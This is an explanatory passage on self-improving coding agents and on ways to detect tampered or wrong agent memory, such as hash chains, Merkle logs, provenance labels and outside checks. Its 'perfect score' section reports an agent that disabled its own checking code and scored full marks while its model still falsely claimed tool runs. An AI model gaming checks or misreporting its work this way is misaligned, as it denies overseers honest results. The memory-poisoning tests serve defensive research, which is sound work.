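In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks and then, if it can still edit code, about fifty more. The best performers on SWE-bench, the collection of real software problems, attempt 200. Any agent that runs and can still edit code stays in the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

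The experiments ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while modifying themselves.

| Test | First agent | Best later agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, up to 200 tasks | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
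| SWE-bench, with the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The improved agents could view and replace small parts of a file, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They could also attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. The results with other models and on the other benchmark are good evidence that most of these changes were useful in general. When the researchers kept the first agent in charge of all modifications, progress soon slowed. Progress also suffered when each agent could build only on the latest version, because one bad change then held back everything after it. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a machine that required proof of improvement at every step would have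 rejected them.

Testing has limits that proof doesn't. The gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search but 16.5 points on the full set, probably because picking the highest of many scores on a small sample favours lucky agents. Small improvements are also hard to detect. Two equally good agents that each solve about half of 200 tasks will typically differ by around five points by chance. Distinguishing a real two-point improvement from chance would take roughly 5,000 tasks per agent, and one run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues note that newer ones need simpler software around them, so rewriting that software may now bring smaller gains.

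A test also measures only what someone has put in it. A test of coding ability would have missed the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues found in their coding agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, each generation of self-improvement could make an agent worse in those respects.

Several later systems change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can be worth developing if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem, instead of between rounds of testing. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience as they improve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes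 a system called Hyperagents that goes further by allowing changes to the procedure for making modifications, and reports that this approach has brought gains in several fields.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used their system on a different fault. When its context was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it had not. They wrote a check that detected these false claims and gave each new agent a score of up to 2.

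Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the false claims. Another reached a perfect 2 after two modifications, but the model still made false claims. The agent had disabled the check by changing code it had been told not to touch. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent left the standard unchanged but corrupted the information fed into it. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want to cheat, because a search that favours high scores will favour a broken measurement over a real but imperfect repair.

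The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents while the agents modified themselves, and found that this made such interference less frequent but did not eliminate it. In the main experiments, the agents also could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed mainly to save computing power, and suggest letting agents modify them in future. They also suggest a safeguard, a part of the system that no agent can modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. For the shop, this part would have to contain the standard, the complaints used as test cases, and the code that records and scores the results.

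## How altered memory can be detected, from inside and with tamper-evident records

A ban on editing a test works only until an agent gets around it, as one agent did when it disabled its own checking code. The owner then needs a way to tell whether a record has changed. The agent might notice signs of alteration in its own memory, or the owner might keep records that expose any later change.

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that something had altered its memory.

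### What an agent can tell from its memory alone

In Orseau and Ring's model, the agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation. Its memory is the list of these action-observation pairs. Its policy uses that list to choose the next action and is deterministic, so the same list always gives the same action. Most theories of ideal agents assume that the outside world can't change the agent's memory. In this model, the environment gives the agent its entire memory at every step, so the environment can change anything in the memory but not the agent's program. A memory is true if it contains one pair for each step that took place and each version only adds a pair to the one before, and counterfeit otherwise.

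Theorem 1 shows that an agent can prove some memories counterfeit. Let o₁ … oₖ₋₁ be the recorded observations, a₁ … aₖ the recorded actions, and π the policy. The memory is counterfeit if

a₁ … aₖ ≠ π(o₁ … oₖ₋₁)

where the right-hand side is the sequence of actions that the policy gives for those observations. Suppose a deterministic shop agent's memory records that it offered a repair for a kettle. The agent runs its policy on everything recorded before that reply, and the policy gives a refund. The agent would never have offered a repair at that point, so the record is false. The test can also expose a changed observation, if the change would have led to a different action.

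Passing the test does not show that a memory is genuine. In the proof of Theorem 2, Orseau and Ring construct an environment that keeps shortening the memory without leaving a trace. With rounds of four steps, it works as follows:

1. The agent starts with an empty memory and goes through four steps, which gives it four genuine pairs.
2. The environment deletes the last two pairs and changes the observation in the second pair, which is now the last.
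3. The agent continues from this memory for four more steps and reaches six pairs.
4. The environment cuts the memory back to four pairs, changes the last observation and starts another round.

Every recorded action still matches the policy, because the changed observation comes after the last remaining action and can't conflict with it, and the agent chooses its later actions with the changed observation already in memory. After ten rounds, the agent has gone through 40 steps but remembers only 20. The number of undetected alterations grows in proportion to time.

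Someone who controlled the shop agent's files could also test its replies repeatedly without the agent detecting it. They could show it a complaint, note the reply, delete the exchange and try a different wording, and the agent would treat each version as the first.

An agent with a reliable clock can detect this trick, because it would have 20 pairs in memory but know that 40 steps had passed. Orseau and Ring therefore also consider forged memories of the right length, but they offer arguments about these instead of proofs.

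| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| An agent can prove some memories counterfeit | Proved (Theorem 1) |
| Without a clock, undetected alterations can keep pace with time | Proved (Theorem 2) |
| In some environments, an agent that acts at random does better than any deterministic one | Proved (Theorem 3) |
| Even with a clock, some environments can deceive a prediction-seeking or reward-seeking agent without limit | Argued |
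| With a clock, no environment can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent more than a finite number of times | Argued, with an acknowledged gap |

The argument about prediction-seeking agents relies on their behaviour becoming predictable. If one environment always shows the agent a 0 and another always shows it a 1, the agent eventually settles into a routine in each. A third environment could then write a complete history for either case, with the right length and actions, and swap one for the other at every step. A reward-seeking agent can be deceived in the same way wherever it stops exploring.

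A knowledge-seeking agent chooses the actions that will teach it most about its environment. If a forger could always predict the agent's next action, two environments could respond identically to that action and differently to all others, and the agent would never find out which one it was in. That would contradict an earlier result that such an agent eventually learns to tell them apart. Its actions must therefore be unpredictable, so a forger can't write convincing histories for long. However, a forger might turn a genuine history into a false one by some systematic substitution, without predicting anything. Orseau and Ring rule out one simple substitution but not all of them.

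Theorem 3 shows a different advantage of being unpredictable. Suppose an agent has two possible actions. The environment records which one the agent takes when it has a certain memory, then keeps restoring that memory and rewards only the other action. A deterministic agent repeats its choice forever and gets no reward, while an agent that chooses by coin toss gets half the maximum.

An agent that acts at random, however, can't use the test from Theorem 1, because rerunning its policy may not produce the same action. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could check its history. Agents built on language models usually have this problem, because their software chooses each word partly at random. They might still notice that a recorded reply is very unlike what they would write, which is evidence of tampering but not proof.

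The test would also miss the agent's own mistakes, such as the entry "refunds please customers". Rerunning the model can suggest whether the agent would have written an entry, but it can't show whether the entry is right.

An agent that suspects tampering could instead estimate which kinds of environment would produce the memory it has. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring define the probability of a memory m as

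P(m) = Σ w(q) × (1/Γ) × Σ γ(t)

The first sum covers every possible environment q, with w(q) as its initial probability. The second covers the steps t at which q would produce m. Each step has a weight γ(t), and Γ is the total of these weights. For example, two environments might start out equally likely and each last ten equally weighted steps. The honest one produces m once, while the dishonest one restores m before every step. They contribute 0.05 and 0.5 respectively, so the agent should be about 91% confident that it is in the dishonest one. This result depends heavily on the weights. Over an unlimited time, the weights must favour early steps to keep the sum finite, and Orseau and Ring suspect that there is no perfect way to choose them.

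### A chain of three entries

Owners have better tools than an agent's introspection. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. To make a digital signature, the signer combines the text with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which becomes invalid if even one letter of the text changes.

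A hash chain links entries by including the hash of each entry in the calculation of the next. For three entries e₁, e₂ and e₃,

h₁ = H(e₁),  h₂ = H(e₂, h₁),  h₃ = H(e₃, h₂)

where H is the hash function. Suppose someone changes "thirty days" to "sixty days" in the first entry of the shop agent's memory. The table shows invented hashes, shortened to two characters.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after a full rebuild |
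|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds only within thirty days | 7a | d3 |
| 2. Kettle refunded on day 45, five stars | c4 | 58 |
| 3. Refunds please customers | 19 | b6 |

The altered first entry gives d3, which doesn't match the stored 7a. If the forger replaces 7a with d3, the second entry fails, because c4 came from a calculation that included 7a. Changing c4 to 58 makes the third entry fail. Once the forger also changes 19 to b6, every link matches again. Anyone who can write to the whole store can therefore rebuild the chain with three short calculations, and a computer could do the same for a million entries in seconds.

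The forgery fails if the latest hash is also stored somewhere the forger can't reach. If the owner emailed "19" to her accountant last night, she can compare it with today's b6 and see that something has changed. The hash covers all three entries but doesn't show which one changed or what it used to say, so she also needs a copy of the old text. The emailed hash also can't protect anything the agent writes after the email.

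Signing every entry stops outsiders from rebuilding the chain, because they lack the private key. But an agent's software has to sign entries automatically, so someone who takes over the agent's computer can probably use its key too. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system that packages and seals the record of an agent's work, acknowledges that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

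Labels stored beside a memory have a similar weakness. In *MEMMARK*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that when someone may have rewritten a whole memory store, the disputed entries and the fields used to verify them come from the same untrusted copy. They instead hide an owner's mark in choices that hardly affect the meaning, such as whether to store "likes oat milk" or "prefers oat milk". A secret key guides these choices, and anyone with the key can later check for the pattern. In their tests, they recovered the whole 40-bit mark from the final memory alone, while the memory kept 99.6% of its usefulness for answering questions about past conversations. The check shows only whose system wrote the memory, and it still relies on extra data stored with each entry, which an attacker can delete but not forge without the key.

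### Checking one entry among a million

To check an early entry in a chain against its latest hash, someone has to process every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. For four entries a, b, c and d, the root is

H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

To prove that c belongs to this tree, the owner supplies H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. An auditor who has c and the root can calculate the remaining hashes and check that the result matches the root. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

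These techniques are much older than AI agents. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that Haber and Stornetta introduced linked hashes for dating documents, and that Schneier and Kelsey adapted them to protect logs on computers that an intruder might later take over. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that identify websites, later used Merkle trees at internet scale.

### Recording where a memory came from

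Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, combine signatures and a Merkle log with a record of derivation. Each entry names its writer and the earlier entries that were in the model's context when the agent wrote it. Each of these parents has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. Entries also have a trust level, which runs from 0 for trusted material, such as the owner's instructions, to 3 for outside text, such as a web page. A new entry c takes the worst level among its influential parents:

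level(c) = max level(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here w(p, c) is the weight of parent p and τ is a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the shop agent summarises the owner's policy (level 0, weight 0.9) and a supplier's web page (level 3, weight 0.6). With τ = 0.3, the summary gets level 3. The agent can still use the summary to answer questions, but the software blocks sensitive actions based on it, such as payments.

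Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites as long as every link stays above the threshold. If the web page had a weight of only 0.2, the summary would count as trusted. Long chains can also lose the label when the estimated influence falls at each step. In one of their simulations, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% a step, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth, so the label survives with a threshold of 0.1 but not with 0.3. The simplest setting gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which preserves all the labels but also marks entries as untrusted when the web page hardly influenced them.

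They tested the design on three kinds of planted memory, using a scripted agent that always obeyed what it retrieved.

| Defence | Entry from an unknown writer | False experience under the agent's own name | Outside text that the agent had summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Signatures and a log | Stopped | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| MemLineage | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

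Signatures and a log stopped only the entry from an unknown writer. In the other two cases, the false entry carried the agent's own valid signature. Because the agent followed a script, the table shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often real attacks succeed. In a small test with live models, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out an action suggested by an outside document in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

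The finer distinctions let agents keep doing useful work. A defence that withheld all stored memories also stopped all three attacks, but it failed all four harmless tasks, which MemLineage completed. Refusing everything near untrusted text blocked all 13 legitimate actions that involved both trusted and untrusted material. A version that checked the source of each detail, such as the recipient of a payment, completed 9 of the 13 and still rejected every detail from an attacker.

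Ouyang and Hou found that writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight retrieved entries took 0.7, which is negligible compared with the time a language model needs to reply. The time to generate a Merkle proof rose eighteenfold between 16 and 256 entries, although they describe it as growing with the number of levels in the tree, which only doubles over that range. The rise is close to the sixteenfold increase in entries, so their software may be going through the whole log for each proof. At that rate, a proof for a million entries would take over a second to generate, although it would still contain only 20 hashes.

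Like OpenClaw's origin labels, these levels show only where an entry came from. If the owner had classified customers' messages as outside text, the levels would keep the refund lesson from justifying a refund, but they would also restrict any correct lesson from customers in the same way.

### Signing every change in a memory's weight

An agent can change a memory's influence without changing its text. In MutMem, by Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, each memory has a weight between 0.1 and 3 that affects how often a search brings it up. Good and bad outcomes change this weight by the formula

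w′ = w × exp(0.2 × tanh(s))

where w is the old weight, w′ the new one and s the number of good outcomes so far minus the number of bad ones. The function tanh keeps the effect of s between −1 and 1. The software signs each change together with the old weight, the new weight and a link to the memory's recorded history. It never overwrites an earlier step, so a later reversal appears as a further entry.

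Saidi tested this on a separate copy of the system. The software rejected unsigned changes, changes outside the permitted range, and signatures copied from another memory or another company. It also detected altered weights and signatures that he planted in the database. A signed change took a median of 4.9 milliseconds and used about 966 bytes, measured over only 20 changes on one machine.

A mistake can become entrenched even when the history is fully signed and every step passes verification. Suppose the refund lesson starts with a weight of 1 and each five-star rating counts as a good outcome. Under the formula, six such ratings in a row raise the weight to the maximum of 3. After forty, s is 40, and because older outcomes never lose their influence, the weight won't begin to fall until the forty-first bad outcome.

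Saidi's experiment with false passages shows even more clearly that an authentic record can be untrue. He added 500 false passages, five for each of 100 questions, and the system signed and kept them all. When a search ignored the system's warning labels, at least one false passage reached the top five results for 94 questions, and the model answered 40% of the questions correctly. When the search used the labels, no false passage reached the top five, and the model answered 65% correctly. The labels came from a detector that looked for suspicious wording shared by several passages. The signatures recorded the detector's results but didn't help find the false passages. Saidi had also adjusted the detector on the same 100 questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would handle new material.

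### Keeping the latest hash outside

The Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, puts the equivalent of the accountant's email on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. It records what an agent proposed to do, which rules and people approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records which sources and software the agent used, and who delegated the work. The software links these events in a hash chain and groups them into batches, each with its own Merkle tree. For batch t, it calculates

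R(t) = H(M(t), R(t − 1))

where M(t) is the root of the batch's tree and R(t − 1) is the previous batch's result. Only R(t), a reference to the previous result and a few details, such as the time, go on the blockchain. The events stay private, but anyone who later receives an event and its proof can check them against the public hash.

Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions and recorded how often each layer of the design revealed the change.

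| Alteration | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With the public hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final event because no later event contained its hash. The trees caught them because the software had already stored the hashes for each batch. A forger who controlled the whole store could change those hashes too, so the 100% detection rate depends on the auditor having an untouched copy of them. The log alone could not reveal a second version of the history, because both versions were internally consistent.

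The full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. The abstract presents the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the added overhead. Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network connected to it, at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed.

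The batch size determines how much recent history is unprotected. At one event a second, batches of 10 leave at most about ten seconds unprotected and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network, while batches of 1,000 leave about 17 minutes unprotected and cost 23 cents.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient for a company's internal audits, so a shop wouldn't need a blockchain for those. They recommend a public ledger mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. They did not test the cheaper alternatives.

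### What a valid record leaves open

A valid signature on "refunds please customers" proves that someone with the agent's key signed exactly those words. The date inside the entry is only the signer's claim. If an outside party received the entry's hash on 3 May, the entry must have existed by then, and if the entry contains a hash published on 2 May, the agent must have completed it after that hash existed. The owner can therefore establish when the lesson was written and, assuming nobody stole the key, who wrote it. But Saidi's limitations begin with the words "Integrity is not truth", and none of these checks gives her evidence that the lesson is true.

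A log can pass every check and still be missing events, either because the agent acted without going through the recorder or because the recorder dropped an event before adding it to the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise completeness. They suggest running the recorder on hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass. In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric captured every expected model call and every call to a tool through the standard interface it monitors. But Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that it captured only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for.

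A derivation record can also fail when an entry doesn't list its parents, meaning the sources it was derived from. Ouyang and Hou found that if the agent stored a summary without naming the outside text behind it, MemLineage treated the summary as trusted and allowed a sensitive action based on it. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries without parents, but it also blocks some legitimate ones, such as sending an email that the user had directly asked the agent to remember.

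### Dating, tracing and reversing an error

Even so, a reliable record helps the owner trace a problem in ways that the current memory alone doesn't allow. The entry for the refund lesson shows when the agent wrote it and from which three transcripts. If she notices a change in behaviour but doesn't know which entry caused it, she can test saved versions of the memory. With 60 nightly versions, she can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, which finds the first bad version in six tests if the problem persisted once it began. The service agent's behaviour changed somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, and a saved version from every round would have narrowed this to a single round in about four tests.

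She can work forwards from the date of the error by following derivation links. These lead from the refund lesson to later entries written with that lesson in context, such as "offer the refund before the customer asks", and then to entries derived from those. This can be fast even in large records. In tests by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 99% of searches through five generations of links took less than 46 milliseconds in a graph with 10 million links.

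The number of results may be a bigger problem. If each entry is in context when the agent writes five new ones, a single entry can have up to 780 descendants after four generations. Many of them may be correct, so the owner should use the list to decide what to examine first rather than delete everything on it.

An operator can restore the version of the memory from before the error, but this also discards whatever the agent has correctly learned since then. Adding back the later entries that don't derive from the error keeps more of that learning but takes more work. Both methods need a full copy of the old text, because nobody can reconstruct an entry from its hash. The old transcripts also have to be left out of the next memory consolidation, or the agent may infer the same mistaken lesson again.

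Saidi's system shows the value of keeping evidence about a mistake. When it saved the first false passage in each group of five, it had no reason to flag it. After the later passages arrived, it went back and labelled the first one too, which was possible because it had deleted nothing. If a label later proved wrong, the system could change it and still show the earlier one.

### When the record has to forget

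A policy of never deleting records conflicts with people's interest in privacy. The customer with the broken kettle might ask the shop to erase her address and complaint, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure in many circumstances. The EU's AI Act, however, requires automatic event logs for high-risk AI systems. A shop's complaints agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the operator of a system that does could have duties both to record and to erase.

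MutMem is the hardest of these designs to reconcile with the customer's request, because its only way to delete a memory is to erase the entire store. MemLineage records a deletion by adding a signed marker with the reason and keeping the original log entry, so no one can secretly remove evidence. The log entry is only a hash, so an operator might be able to delete the text separately, but Ouyang and Hou do not describe how.

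Storing the text separately from its hash resolves much of the conflict, because a chain or tree remains valid as long as the hashes survive. The hashes can still reveal information about the text. A ten-digit telephone number has only ten billion possible values, so a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the operator destroys the random value along with the text.

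Bindschaedler and colleagues propose encrypting the text and destroying the key. Their software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so an event's key can be derived again after it is deleted. Destroying the batch key would make the batch's other events unreadable too, unless the operator first re-encrypted them with new keys. The software also derives the batch key from a master key, so secure erasure seems to require replacing that as well. The log would still contain the time of each event and the tool involved. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the remaining data and the operator's retention policy.

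The customer's address may also remain in summaries, and derivation links can help the owner find them. When NovaFabric removes a secret, it adds a signed statement recording the removal without revealing the secret. In the latest test, it removed all 14 kinds of planted password or access key and left nine harmless lookalikes intact. However, Seyedkazemi Ardebili had repaired its rules before that test and had withdrawn an earlier measurement.

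The shop could keep its rules and lessons for years, since they rarely need to name anyone, and delete customers' transcripts after a few months. If someone questioned the refund lesson after that, the owner could still prove that the agent had derived it from three transcripts, but she could no longer read them. She would therefore need to review each lesson before the shop deletes the transcripts behind it.

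## How outside checks test what a memory says

To check a lesson such as "refunds please customers", the shop's owner has to compare it with something the agent's memory did not produce. This could be the result of a new action, a record the agent cannot edit, or the verdict of an independent reviewer.

### Fresh results from the world

Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, describe a software module that tests an agent's stored experience against what happens now. The name is short for Global Verifier. The memory holds records of a situation, an action and its outcome. Each time the agent acts, the module takes these steps:

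1. It finds the stored records of the same action in a matching situation.
2. It calculates how often the new outcome occurs in those records. If the share is below a set threshold, the outcome counts as a surprise.
3. After a set number of surprises in a row, it repeats the action and notes the outcomes.
4. It replaces the old records for that situation and action with the new ones.

Suppose the shop agent's memory records twenty deliveries from the kettle supplier, all on Tuesdays. One Thursday delivery might just be due to a public holiday, but three Thursday deliveries in a row would trigger a check.

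Yin and Du also calculate how many repetitions are enough:

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here α is the number of repetitions, K the number of possible outcomes, ε the largest acceptable total error in their estimated probabilities, and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding that error. If an action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. If it has two possible results and the owner wants each probability to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the formula gives 220 repetitions. Repeating an action that many times is easy in a simulation but impossible when handling a customer's complaint.

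Yin and Du had agents learn a task, then changed the task. One task was FrozenLake, a grid that the agent has to cross without falling into a hole. They moved the holes twice and measured GPT-4o's success over twenty rounds each time.

| Memory | Original grid | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Simple retrieval | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple retrieval with GLOVE | 80% | 75% | 80% |
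| MemoryBank, in which old records fade | 80% | 0% | 45% |
| MemoryBank with GLOVE | 80% | 70% | 65% |

These gains are too large to be chance. In ten repeated runs with another model, Qwen3-30B, simple retrieval scored 0% after the second change without GLOVE and 75% with it. However, the memories were correct when the agents wrote them and only became outdated later, so the experiments show that GLOVE can correct stale facts but don't show whether it can correct a bad inference.

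Yin and Du also compared GLOVE with simpler rules, such as keeping only the latest outcome. Under that rule, an agent recorded that moving down led to a hole. The second change made the square safe, but the agent did not move down once in 381 actions, so it never found out. The agent on the simulated island that stopped placing blocks was entrenched in the same way. With 310 interactions each, GLOVE achieved 31 successes and the best simpler rule 18, although GLOVE spent 30 of its interactions on checks. Yin and Du say GLOVE retests suspect records even when the agent avoids the action. But the algorithm they set out starts a check only after the agent has taken the action and the outcome was a surprise, so it doesn't show how GLOVE would do this.

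Some actions, such as sending a payment, are too dangerous or expensive to repeat just to check a memory. For these, GLOVE has a slower mode that withholds the contradicted records and waits for the situation to occur again. After the two changes in FrozenLake, this mode recovered at episodes 32 and 54, compared with episodes 26 and 45 when GLOVE could repeat actions.

GLOVE would probably leave the refund lesson in place, because refunds usually earn good ratings and so cause no surprise. Yin and Du themselves warn that agreement with observed results does not replace checks on safety, fairness or what people want.

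### A reference record and two gates

The owner could instead compare the memory with a record that the agent cannot rewrite. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), which places a layer of software between an agent and its memory. They measure drift as

drift = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

where M is the current memory and K is the reference. E is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the reference had the embedding (4, 3) and the memory (3, 4), the similarity would be (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the drift 0.04. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

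In an example from Lam and colleagues, an agent's memory changes from "I like mild spicy food" to "likes spicy food" and then to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending chicken wings with one of the world's hottest peppers. Such a change may have only a small effect on the formula's result, because an embedding captures the topic of a text better than its exact claims. "Refunds within thirty days" and "refunds within sixty days" probably have very similar embeddings. A single score for a whole memory can also hide one dangerous line among thousands of harmless ones.

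The choice of reference matters even more. Ideally, K would be the truth, but no complete record of it exists, so Lam and colleagues suggest approximating it with a permanent log of raw observations. The shop's log would include forty conversations in which a refund preceded a good rating, so a memory containing the refund lesson would match it well. The owner's written policy would be a better reference for this lesson, though it doesn't cover when the supplier delivers.

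SSGM also has a gate for writing and a gate for reading. The write gate compares each proposed entry with a protected set of core facts and rejects any entry that contradicts them. If the core facts include the thirty-day limit, the gate should reject "give refunds at any time". It would admit "refunds please customers", which is consistent with the limit. Lam and colleagues suggest using automatic tests to detect contradictions, but such tests usually rely on a language model, which may misread an entry in the same way as the agent.

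The read gate checks that the user has permission to see an entry and that the entry is still fresh. Freshness falls according to

w = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the entry, and η and κ set the speed and shape of the decline. With η = 30 days, κ = 1 and a minimum freshness of 0.5, an entry drops out after 21 days without use. The refund lesson would stay fresh indefinitely because the agent uses it every day. A warning about a rare wiring fault would disappear, even if it were true and important.

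The third safeguard is to correct the memory against the log at regular intervals. If each rewrite adds an error of at most 0.002, the total after 250 rewrites could reach 0.5. According to Lam and colleagues' theorem, correcting the memory after every ten rewrites keeps the total within 0.02 plus whatever error each correction leaves behind. But the theorem assumes, and doesn't prove, that every correction brings the remaining error below a fixed limit. The main practical question is whether software can do this.

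Lam and colleagues propose SSGM but report no experiments. They offer hypotheses for others to test, including that drift will level off in tasks of more than 100 turns. The delayed and reversed updates described earlier suggest that even a faithful log won't help unless the software uses it when the facts change.

### An evaluator that shares the agent's memory

Neither GLOVE nor SSGM judges whether a lesson is safe. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, add such a judgement while the memory is developing. In their system, a component called the executor solves tasks with the help of stored lessons. A second component, the evaluator, estimates how much each lesson contributed to the result and writes a short note about its risks. The usefulness score Q of a lesson then changes by the formula

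Q′ = Q + 0.2 × c × (r − Q)

where c is the lesson's contribution, from 0 to 1, and r is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. A new lesson starts at 0.5. If it contributed fully to a correct answer, its score rises to 0.6, and if it contributed fully to a wrong one, its score falls to 0.4. Lessons with higher scores are more likely to come up again.

The evaluator is a language model that reads the executor's trajectory and the shared memory, and Cheng and colleagues do not name a separate model for the role. The only outside information is r, which shows whether the answer was right, so the evaluator is not an outside check on safety. The formula for a lesson's score doesn't include the evaluator's view of its risks. A dangerous shortcut that produces correct answers will therefore gain in score, and the only protection is the warning beside it. The evaluator also cannot reject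 a lesson, since every new one enters the memory with its note attached.

Cheng and colleagues used a more independent test. At several points they froze the memory and asked the agent a fixed set of questions about safety, privacy, fairness, truthfulness and robustness. They used the answers only to measure the result, not to change the memory. The table gives averages of their published scores for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B across science, mathematics, tool use and programming.

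| System | Task accuracy | Trustworthy answers, empty memory | Trustworthy answers, final memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, an earlier memory system | 77.1% | 71.2% | 67.0% |
| ReasoningBank with a safety prompt | 76.5% | 71.1% | 67.4% |
| ReasoningBank with a separate safety filter | 74.3% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| TAME | 79.2% | 73.5% | 72.4% |

TAME lost about one point of trustworthiness as its memory grew, while ReasoningBank lost about four. The separate filter limited the loss as well as TAME did but lowered task accuracy. TAME's advantage over the filter is therefore clearer in accuracy than in safety.

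It is also uncertain how much the evaluator contributed. When Cheng and colleagues removed the risk notes and contribution scores from TAME in the science tests, trustworthiness fell by at most 1.6 points. An agent with no memory system averaged 66.0%, but TAME scored 73.5% before it had stored anything, so its method of managing lessons can't explain most of its advantage.

Ten graduate students checked the system's automatic verdicts and risk notes in 50 cases and judged 91.7% of them accurate. They were asked whether a given verdict was correct, which makes agreement easier than if they had first written their own.

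### Test questions before and after each change

The owner could also use the frozen-memory test to screen changes before the agent adopts them. She would run two copies of the agent on the same questions, one with the old memory and one with the new. She would write the questions and decide the correct answers herself, and keep both where the agent can't read them. One question might come from a customer who wants to return a working kettle on the forty-fifth day. If the agent explains the policy with the old memory but grants a refund with the new one, she knows the change has altered its behavior.

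A random sample of 40 complaints has an 87% chance of including at least one that is affected by a change, if the change affects 5% of all complaints. If the change affects only 1%, the chance falls to 33%. The owner should therefore deliberately add rare but serious cases, such as a caller who may be trying to find a former partner's address. A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs, so she needs to repeat each question before concluding that the memory caused a different answer.

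The test questions become less useful if the agent can learn from them. The software should discard the transcript of each test, or the agent may later turn it into lessons. Even without seeing the questions, an agent that proposes many changes will eventually propose one that passes by chance, so the owner should replace some questions from time to time.

### How many entries to check

Test questions show how a memory affects behaviour, but they may never call up a particular false entry. An auditor can look for false entries directly by reading a random sample. If a share f of a large memory is false and the auditor reads n entries, the probability of finding at least one false entry is

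P = 1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

where d is the probability that the auditor recognises a false entry on reading it. If 2% of the entries are false, the results are:

| Entries read | Auditor recognises every false entry | Auditor recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% |

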